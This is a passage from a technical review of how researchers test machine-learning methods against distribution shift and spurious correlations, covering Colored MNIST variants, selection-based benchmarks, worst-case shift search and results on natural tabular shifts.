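IRM's 46.8% is hard to compare with the original 66.9%, partly because IRM needs a lot of data on this task. When Ahuja and colleagues ran the original construction, IRM's test error was 75% with 5,000 training images, the same as ERM's, and fell to 33% with 60,000.

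The order of the steps also matters. The KerHRM version, as described, assigns the colour before adding the label noise. Colour would then be a noisy copy of the preliminary label, which the digit already determines, so it would add nothing once the digit is known and an ideal model would ignore it. It would also match the final label for only 71% of the training images. ERM's accuracies of 84.5% and 10.6% are almost exactly what predicting from colour alone would give if colour copied the noisy label, so the code probably added the noise first.

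### A hidden common cause

If a hidden variable influences V and affects Y only through S, V adds no information about Y once S is known, as under covariate-based selection. If the hidden variable also affects Y directly, V provides information about the part of Y that S leaves unexplained.

Ahuja and colleagues build the second case into Colored MNIST by using the label flip as the hidden cause. They flip a quarter of the labels as before, but the colour now indicates whether a label was flipped. This indication is correct for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The best strategy in training is to read the digit and reverse the answer if the colour indicates a flip. This is right 85% of the time across the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

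Colour on its own does not predict the label here. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that 70% of the images with label 1 have colour code 0 in the first environment, and describe colour as correlated with the label. But if half the digits belong to each class, 70% of the images with label 0 also have that code. V can be uncorrelated with Y and still change a model's predictions completely, because it is informative in combination with S. A tester who checks only the correlation between V and Y would miss this effect.

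Their regression experiments measure error as the distance from the causal coefficients, which raises a different problem. The hidden variables also influence S, so S carries some information about them, and the best coefficients for predicting Y from S differ from the causal ones. Because the hidden variables and the noise in S grow together from one environment to the next, the best predictive coefficients are the same in every environment and so are stable by the definition used here. A method that learned f(S) perfectly would therefore still get a positive error. With ten covariates, IRM was closer to the causal coefficients than ERM at 50 training points (0.59 against 1.48). By 2,000 points both were at 0.07, because ERM has little asymptotic bias in this case.

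### The same images built by selection

Ahuja and colleagues made a selection-based version of the digits too. They left out the label noise, coloured each image at random and kept it with probability 0.9 if colour matched the label and 0.1 otherwise. The second training environment used 0.8 and 0.2, and the test environment 0.1 and 0.9. Colour therefore matches the label as often as in the original Colored MNIST. These are the test errors of the three versions, in per cent:

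| Training images | Selection, ERM | Selection, IRM | Anti-causal, ERM | Anti-causal, IRM | Hidden cause, ERM | Hidden cause, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| 10,000 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.3 |
| 60,000 | 8.2 | 9.6 | 72.0 | 32.8 | 67.6 | 44.9 |

On the selected images, ERM improves steadily with more data and ends up slightly ahead of IRM. In the other two versions, ERM stays worse than guessing at every sample size. The selection rule uses the label, but the label has no noise, so this amounts to selecting on S. Colour therefore adds no information about the label once the digit is known. Ahuja and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, ERM and IRM converge to the same solution and need similar amounts of data.

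The gap in the table between the selection and anti-causal versions must come from label noise, not from how the correlation was built in. Selection keeps exactly half the images of every digit, and nine tenths of those have the matching colour. Copying a noiseless label to the colour code and flipping the code 10% of the time gives the same distribution, so the two versions differ only in label noise. The noise also limits accuracy, since even a perfect digit classifier is wrong 25% of the time when a quarter of the labels are flipped.

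These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which IRM beat ERM on selected data, because the linear model used there could not represent f(S). An anti-causal test needs only a noisy target, not a misspecified model.

Pasting cut-out objects onto new backgrounds follows the same logic as recolouring. If the object determines the label, the background adds no information beyond it, so ERM's reliance on the background must come from limited data or from the way the network trains. Selection can only keep combinations that already exist in the pool, whereas pasting lets an experimenter put the same bird on land and on water and compare the two predictions directly. However, the pasted images may not look like real photographs.

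### Imposing selection on real data

With real records, the tester usually can't redraw V, so selection is the obvious choice. In 2018, Kuang and colleagues applied it to data from a handbag advertisement on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. About 15,000 users had clicked "like" and 93,000 "dislike". The covariates included age, gender, number of friends, type of phone and privacy settings, all converted to binary values. Kuang and colleagues picked covariates that were not associated with the response and used label-based selection to create an association. They trained on data with a bias rate of 0.6 for four such covariates and tested at other rates. Their reweighting method gave the most stable predictions.

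Picking covariates with no association is a sensible precaution, but they may still be relevant once the others are known. For example, the colour in the hidden-cause version of Colored MNIST would pass this check.

Selecting on the response also changes the share of users who like the advertisement. In the full data, 14% of users clicked "like". With a single covariate that equals 1 for 30% of users and is unrelated to the response, selection would lower this share to about 8% at a bias rate of 0.9 and raise it to about 24% at a rate of 0.1. Part of the difference in error between such environments could then come from the change in P(Y), whatever weight the model gives to V.

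Kuang and colleagues also use selection for tuning. They don't know which covariates are unstable, so they create validation sets by selecting on those with little estimated effect after reweighting. This makes the validation partly circular, because if the method wrongly classifies an unstable covariate as stable, its correlation with Y will not vary across the validation sets, and tuning will not reveal the mistake.

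Liu and colleagues ran the car insurance test at five strengths of the correlation between sex and buying. Across this test and two others on real data, HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments. As explained earlier, the insurance scores are weak evidence about misspecification because the rule uses the label.

A tester who does not know f(S) can still select by covariates rather than by the label, using a fitted model's prediction in place of f(S). The model can be quite inaccurate without invalidating the test, but it should be fitted on separate records, because otherwise its predictions could reflect the labels it helps to select. If V is irrelevant at a given S, its correlation with Y cannot exceed the correlation between f(S) and Y, which may be low for an outcome like buying insurance.

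The tester still has to assume that V is independent of Y given S in the original records. Comparing regressions of Y on the supposed S in two selected data sets cannot show whether this is true, because a misspecified regression can give different coefficients even when P(Y|S) is the same in both.

### Letting an optimiser choose the shift

A hand-made rule tests only the change the tester had in mind. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, search for the most harmful change instead. They take a trained model and find the part of the test data, of a given size, on which its average loss is highest. The user specifies which variables must keep their distribution and which may shift. If S is fixed and V may shift, the problem is to choose a selection rule h(S, V), with values between 0 and 1, that maximises

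E[h(S, V) × loss] / q, subject to E[h(S, V) | S] = q for every value of S.

The rule keeps a share q of the data. Selection is covariate-based and normalized within each value of S, as described earlier, so P(S) and P(Y|S, V) stay fixed. At each value of S, the optimal rule keeps the share q of points with the highest expected loss.

The method can measure how extreme a hand-made test is. In environment A of the invented binary example, V agrees with S for 90% of points, and predicting that Y equals V is wrong 26% of the time. On the worst half of the data, this error rises to 32%. To reach the 74% error of environment B, the optimiser must select only the worst 11%. Predicting that Y equals S is wrong 20% of the time on every subset the optimiser can select.

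The optimiser must not select points based on Y. Otherwise, it could collect the 20% of points where Y differs from S, and a model that relies only on S would be wrong on all of them. Any model that makes errors, including the best possible one, would fail a test built this way.

With continuous covariates, the expected loss at each combination of S and V is unknown, so Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it with flexible machine-learning models. They fit the models on one part of the data, apply them to another, and correct for the resulting bias. For a real diagnostic model, they compared the worst 60% of the data under two kinds of shift. When all covariates could shift, the worst subset had a very different age distribution from the original data. When only the doctors' decisions to order tests could shift, the age distribution stayed the same. Like any selection, the method cannot test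 situations that are missing from the data, such as events that occur only in intensive care when the records come from an emergency department.

Choosing q is difficult too. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates this with a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. The order is an effect of the disease, so it is an anti-causal V. In one simple version, the worst 20% subset corresponds to a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

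They therefore limit the change in the mechanism itself. A shift adds δ₁ to sick patients' log-odds of being tested and δ₀ to healthy patients', and the optimiser searches for the worst pair within a set distance of zero. To estimate the loss under a given shift, they can weight each existing record by its probability under the new testing policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weights depend on the disease but average to 1 for every combination of age and disease, so they leave the joint distribution of age and disease unchanged. The same normalization would repair one defect of label-based selection by keeping P(Y|S) fixed, although V would still be informative.

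For large shifts, reweighting can give a few records enormous weights, and finding the worst shift becomes a hard optimisation problem. Thams and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation around the original distribution, which works best for small shifts. On a task of classifying gender from images, the approximation found shifts that did more damage than those found by direct reweighting, took far less time, and estimated accuracy more reliably.

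Log-odds can also be used to measure the size of the reversal in Colored MNIST. The log-odds that colour matches the label differ by 0.8 between the two training environments, and the test environment differs from them by 3.6 and 4.4. Thams and colleagues warn that methods designed for arbitrarily large shifts can be too cautious when the real shifts are limited. In the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time, the log-odds would have to fall by 1.1 before colour stopped being a better predictor than the digit.

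## What these tests show about naturally occurring shifts

Researchers use scores on selection-based tests to argue that a method that recovers f(S) from selected data will also predict well when a model moves from one real population to another. This follows only if the observed covariates include a set S with the same P(Y|S) in both populations. The relationship between V and Y must change so much that a model does better without V. Ordinary models must also rely on V because they are misspecified, which is the cause of failure that the tests create.

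The tester arranges all of this when the data is synthetic. In real data, P(Y|X) often changes between places, at least in tables about people and traffic. But many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in V, so they cannot show whether a method would still work under one.

### Results on natural splits

Several of the papers that use synthetic tests also divide real data by some attribute, such as state or the year a house was built. They train on one part and test on the others. Nobody selects on V, so any change in its correlations between the parts occurs naturally.

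In the air pollution test on ten US states described earlier, the reweighting method DWR outperformed the other methods only in states where the weather differed a lot from the training state's. Kuang and colleagues attribute its weaker results elsewhere to the variance that the weights add. DWR's predictions were still the most stable across all ten states.

The measure of distance between two states compares only their average weather, so it does not show whether P(Y|X), the relationship between weather and pollution, also differs. It may differ, because particle levels also depend on traffic, industry and dust, none of which is among the covariates.

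Shen and colleagues tested their method, SRDO, on house prices from King County in the United States. They divided the houses into six periods by year built and trained on those built between 1900 and 1919. SRDO did about as well as the baselines in the first two periods and much better in the last four. Every method's error grew with distance from the training period. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of split for HRM, and Yu and colleagues found that averaging the weights improved the reweighting methods in most periods.

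All the sales took place between May 2014 and May 2015, so this test compares old houses with new ones in a single market. Shen and colleagues list the year built among the predictors, and unlike in a selection-based test, the training and test periods do not overlap. A linear model therefore has to learn the effect of a house's age from two decades and extrapolate it over the next century. If the slope is wrong by $500 a year, the predicted difference between a house built in 1919 and one built in 2015 is wrong by $48,000. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a method could do well by estimating that one slope better, whether or not any correlation is spurious.

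The Adult data set contains personal details and whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Liu and colleagues divided it into ten environments by sex and race and trained on 693 people from one environment and 200 from another. HRM did best in 16 of 18 test environments, as mentioned earlier, but that count also covers the tests on house prices and on car insurance data with an artificial correlation. Yu and colleagues trained on white women and tested on the other nine groups. Averaging helped most in the five groups of men.

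Yu and colleagues also trained models on census data from Alabama or South Carolina and tested them on the other states, for five tasks such as predicting employment and travel time. Averaging improved every reweighting method on every task. This result compares reweighting with and without averaging, so it does not show that reweighting beats an ordinary model.

In an advertising test, Shen and colleagues trained models on WeChat users in their twenties and tested them on five age groups. SRDO helped when the groups differed a lot, but the overall gain was moderate. They suggest that the covariates were less collinear than in the house price data, leaving SRDO less error to remove.

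These results mostly agree with the synthetic ones. The methods gain when the test data differ a lot from the training data, and may lose when they do not. But the same researchers designed the methods and chose the splits, and they did not check whether P(Y|S) was the same across the parts of the data.

### How often P(Y|X) changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made such a check on several tabular data sets in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Jiashuo Liu and Peng Cui, who co-wrote the paper, also developed HRM, so this evidence does not come from opponents of invariant learning.

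They began with splits by sex and race. For Adult, they trained a model on white men and tested it on non-white women. They then computed the relative regret,

(error of the model trained on the source) / (lowest error of any such model on the target) − 1,

where the source is the population that supplies the training data and the target is the one where the model has to predict. The regret was small for Adult and four similar splits, which suggests that P(Y|X) is largely the same across these groups. So the income test comes close to meeting the assumption behind selection-based tests. But the model in question was XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and it transferred almost as well as a model trained on the target. That leaves an invariant method little to gain. HRM's advantage on Adult may have depended on its small training set of 893 people.

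Shifts between places were different. To find out why a model loses accuracy, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared source and target on covariate values that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the two densities, they gave each x a weight proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

When the covariates follow this shared distribution, any remaining difference in the model's error must come from a change in P(Y|X). The rest of the drop in performance comes from the change in the covariates.

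Among 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, a changed P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of pairs. (The introduction of the paper puts this share at 80%.) These are seven of the shifts they examined:

| Shift | Loss of accuracy, in points | Share due to a change in Y given X | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
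| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

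The last column comes from 22 algorithms with 200 configurations each. It measures how closely their accuracies on source and target follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The 87% covers only pairs of places where the shift caused a large loss, so it does not mean that P(Y|X) changes substantially between most pairs.

The shift in the last row is covariate-based selection on real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues took people from California and drew 80% of the source from those aged 25 or younger, then reversed the proportions for the target. Selecting on age does not change P(Y|X), and the decomposition correctly attributes none of the loss to such a change. But some of the 11.2 points may be unavoidable. Few young people earn more than $50,000, so their incomes are easy to predict, and even an ideal model would probably do worse on an older sample.

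**Why P(Y|X) changes.** Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect missing covariates. Suppose that Y depends on S and on a variable C that nobody recorded, and that P(Y|S, C) is the same everywhere. In environment e,

Pₑ(Y | S) = Σ_c P(Y | S, C = c) × Pₑ(C = c | S),

so P(Y|S) changes whenever the distribution of C does. To take an invented example, let 70% of graduates earn above a threshold in high-wage areas and 30% in low-wage areas. If nine in ten graduates in the source live in high-wage areas, 66% of them earn above it. If only one in ten does in the target, 34% do. No weighting of the source data by the recorded covariates can reveal this difference.

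*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation and contrasts tables with images. People everywhere label similar pictures in much the same way, and a picture usually contains what they need to label it. A fixed P(Y|S) is therefore more plausible for recognising animals than for predicting incomes.

Covariate-based selection leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so it cannot explain a natural shift that changes P(Y|X). Such a shift could still be anti-causal, as in Colored MNIST, where P(Y|X) changes because X includes the colour. The decomposition would attribute the resulting loss entirely to the change in P(Y|X), even though the shape of the digit is a stable S. Showing that no useful S exists would require also testing a model that uses only the covariates that ought to be stable.

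### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran a test of this sort on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set came with natural divisions, or domains. For every task they consulted the research literature and formed several sets of features:

- Causal features, which almost certainly influence the target and which the target is unlikely to influence in return.
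- Arguably causal features, which include the causal ones and others that plausibly influence the target, even if the target may also influence them.
- All features.
- Anti-causal features, which are effects of the target. Only some tasks had these.

For diabetes, the domains were groups defined by race. Of 25 features, four counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13 were arguably causal, such as obesity and diet. Six were anti-causal, including high blood pressure and heart disease.

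Nastl and Hardt then trained a wide range of models on each set of features and tuned them on data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, the best model with all features was more accurate than the best model with causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. The best model with arguably causal features fell in between. Using only causal features also did not reduce the loss of accuracy in the new domain. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains.

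On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and several related methods typically did about as well as standard models that used only the causal or arguably causal features. IRM had clearly beaten ERM under synthetic selection, so this is direct evidence that such a lead need not carry over to naturally occurring shifts.

The results weaken the idea of a stable S less than they first appear to. A feature can be stable without being a cause. If diabetes raises blood pressure in the same way in every group, blood pressure remains a reliable sign of diabetes, and a model should use it. The causal sets were also very incomplete. The causal model for predicting deaths in hospital used five features, while the full model used 7,491. The other features can stand in for the missing causes.

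The theory behind causal prediction also offers a worst-case guarantee rather than good accuracy on a typical new domain. If the model includes every direct cause of Y, its causal coefficients minimise the largest error over arbitrarily strong interventions on the features. Under mild interventions, other coefficients may do much better. Nastl and Hardt confirmed in their own simulations that causal features do better only when the shift is strong. They do not dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions seldom hold in data like theirs, and they ask its supporters to produce real benchmarks on which causal methods perform better.

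*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features had an unstable relationship with the target, while some non-causal features had a stable one. It argues that because Nastl and Hardt did not check the features for stability, they showed that the assumptions fail, not that stable predictors generalise badly.

This correction is fair, but it removes much of the approach's practical appeal. If causes can be unstable and effects stable, an analyst can't choose S from causal knowledge alone. The analyst needs data from several domains to find out which relationships hold, and even those may fail in the next domain. Nastl and Hardt also did not test the decorrelation methods described earlier, so their study is only indirect evidence about DWR and SVI.

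### How much V's correlation has to change

V can become harmful long before its correlation reverses, so a shift can do damage without the complete reversals found in half of the usual test grid, which may be rare in practice. The Gaussian example from the section on misspecification shows this. In that example, Y is L + G plus noise, and the model omits G. The predictor trained by least squares is L/3 + 2V/3, and the best predictor without V is 5L/7. The table shows how these two fixed predictors perform as the strength and sign of selection in the test data vary.

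| Correlation between V and L + G in the test data | Excess error with V | Excess error with L alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83, as in training | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| −0.83 | 1.30 | 0.36 |

The two predictors are equally good at a correlation of about 0.57. If the correlation falls below that, the model is better off without V, even though V and Y still move in the same direction. (Errors are highest at zero correlation partly because L and G vary more without selection.)

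A moderate weakening could therefore justify using an invariant method. But a natural shift can also be too small to justify one, as in the second row, and discarding V then lowers accuracy on both the training and test data.

### What natural benchmarks cannot detect

If a benchmark's test data resemble the second row, the model that uses V is more accurate in both environments. Among models that differ mainly in how well they use V, higher accuracy on the training distribution then goes with higher accuracy on the test distribution. Researchers have found this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", on many benchmarks. It suggests that the best preparation for new data is to train the most accurate ordinary model.

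Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern comes from the choice of test data. They call a benchmark "misspecified" if it does not contain the shift it is supposed to test. If spurious correlations lowered test accuracy, the models that exploit them best should score higher in training and lower in the test. Many popular benchmarks have no such harmful shift. ERM often comes first on these, but that is weak evidence that it would cope with a harmful shift.

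Colored MNIST does contain a harmful shift. ERM on the coloured images had higher training accuracy than ERM on greyscale images but failed in the test, so choosing between them by training accuracy would give the wrong model. Training accuracy can mislead in the same way in a selection-based test with positive and negative bias rates, which is the main argument for constructing reversals deliberately.

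Source and target accuracy are not always linearly related on tabular data. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' WhyShift benchmark, the linear fit was poor for most shifts between places, with an R² as low as 0.04. Source accuracy therefore predicts little about target accuracy in these cases, whereas a harmful V would produce a negative relationship. When P(Y|X) changes because of a missing covariate, models can gain or lose accuracy for many reasons unrelated to V.

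A benchmark may also contain harmful shifts that its overall score hides. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present OODSelect, a method for finding such shifts. According to MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models on data from one setting, applied them to another, and looked for test examples that the most accurate models in the first setting got wrong. In widely used benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues found coherent subsets on which models with higher accuracy on the original distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set.

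The search selects on model errors, and therefore on the labels. Like the optimisers described earlier, it could collect points with unusual noise, on which better models do worse even when no spurious correlation is involved. A negative relationship on a selected subset is therefore not enough to show that V is the cause. Salaudeen and colleagues separated out the examples that models misclassify most, to avoid confusing difficult cases with spurious correlations. The coherence of the subsets is also evidence against pure noise. The most convincing check would be to identify the V in a subset and change only that.

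If such subsets are common, harmful shifts occur in natural data but usually alongside harmless ones. A model that looks safe on average would then perform badly at a hospital whose patients mostly resemble one of these subsets. A constructed reversal cannot show how often this happens, because the tester chooses the proportion of reversed environments.

### Whether misspecification is the cause in real data

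In synthetic tests, the researchers make sure that the model cannot fit f(S), but natural splits don't guarantee this. In the air quality and house price experiments of Kuang and Shen, every baseline was a linear regression, with or without a penalty. Pollution and house prices are unlikely to be exactly linear in their predictors, so misspecification is a plausible cause of the baselines' failures. The obvious remedy is a more flexible model, but neither experiment included one.

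Liu, Wang and colleagues tested flexible models, including ensembles of decision trees, which can represent interactions such as S₁S₂S₃. These ensembles were competitive with the other methods but still lost a lot of accuracy on new populations. For most of the damaging shifts, the main reason was a change in P(Y|X), so even a model that fitted the source perfectly would be wrong about the target.

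Two comparisons could separate these causes in a natural split where a linear invariant method beats linear regression on the target population. The first is to train boosted trees on the source without an invariance penalty. If they do as well as the invariant method on the target, misspecification was probably responsible. If they do not, the tester can fit the same trees to a sample from the target. If this greatly improves predictions at covariate values that the source also covers well, it suggests that P(Y|X) changed. Reliance on V that remains after both checks may come from limited data or from the way the model trains.

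When P(Y|X) changes, Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend finding out where. Between California and Puerto Rico, it differed most among graduates in management, business and education jobs. An analyst can then collect target data on that group or record a missing covariate. They also found that a small validation set from the target helped a great deal. In the synthetic tests, the learner is meant to know nothing about the test environments, so it can't use such a set.

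### Whether synthetic rankings carry over

In Liu and colleagues' own experiments with HRM, the rankings on synthetic data carried over fairly well to real data. HRM came first and IRM beat ERM on both, while DRO did poorly on both. EIIL was inconsistent. However, Nastl and Hardt's results on a larger, independently chosen set of tasks suggest that IRM's advantage over ERM does not carry over to real data.

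Image benchmarks give similar reasons for caution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets, with three ways of choosing hyperparameters, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched the state of the art on all seven. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes from this line of work that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. It also cites WILDS, a collection of ten real-world data sets, including satellite images and tissue samples. Even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still had large drops in performance on WILDS.

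These comparisons have the weakness that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues identified: a method designed for harmful changes in V cannot show its advantage on data without such changes. For example, the method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) was only competitive in average accuracy on real data, but had the best accuracy on the worst domain. The paper calls for more real data sets with such worst cases.

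Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of algorithms changed from shift to shift, so no single synthetic ranking could predict every natural one. They also found that DRO methods were sensitive to their configuration. A test based on covariate selection can be expected, at most, to predict rankings for natural shifts that leave P(Y|X) unchanged and change V's correlation by a similar amount.

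For large pretrained models, the link is even weaker. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights, which may contain information about that domain. A model pretrained on millions of images of dogs in many places may already have learned to ignore the grass. That knowledge is useless on a synthetic table of unnamed Gaussian columns. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* tries to exploit such knowledge by using a language model's numerical representations as features, and evaluates them on 7,650 natural shifts between places.

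However, more data and larger models may not be enough. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen criticises the common assumption that standard training on very large data sets guarantees accuracy in use. The benchmarks that seem to support this assumption often contain no harmful shifts.

None of these studies measures how well a method's rank on selection-based tests predicts its rank on natural shifts. Researchers could measure this by running the same methods on a selection-based test at several bias rates and on many natural pairs of populations. They would need to group the natural pairs by how much P(Y|X) changed and how much each covariate's correlation with Y changed. If the selection-based ranking predicted the natural one only where P(Y|X) was stable and some correlations had weakened sharply, the tests would be valid for that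 kind of shift, and an analyst could check for it before relying on the scores.
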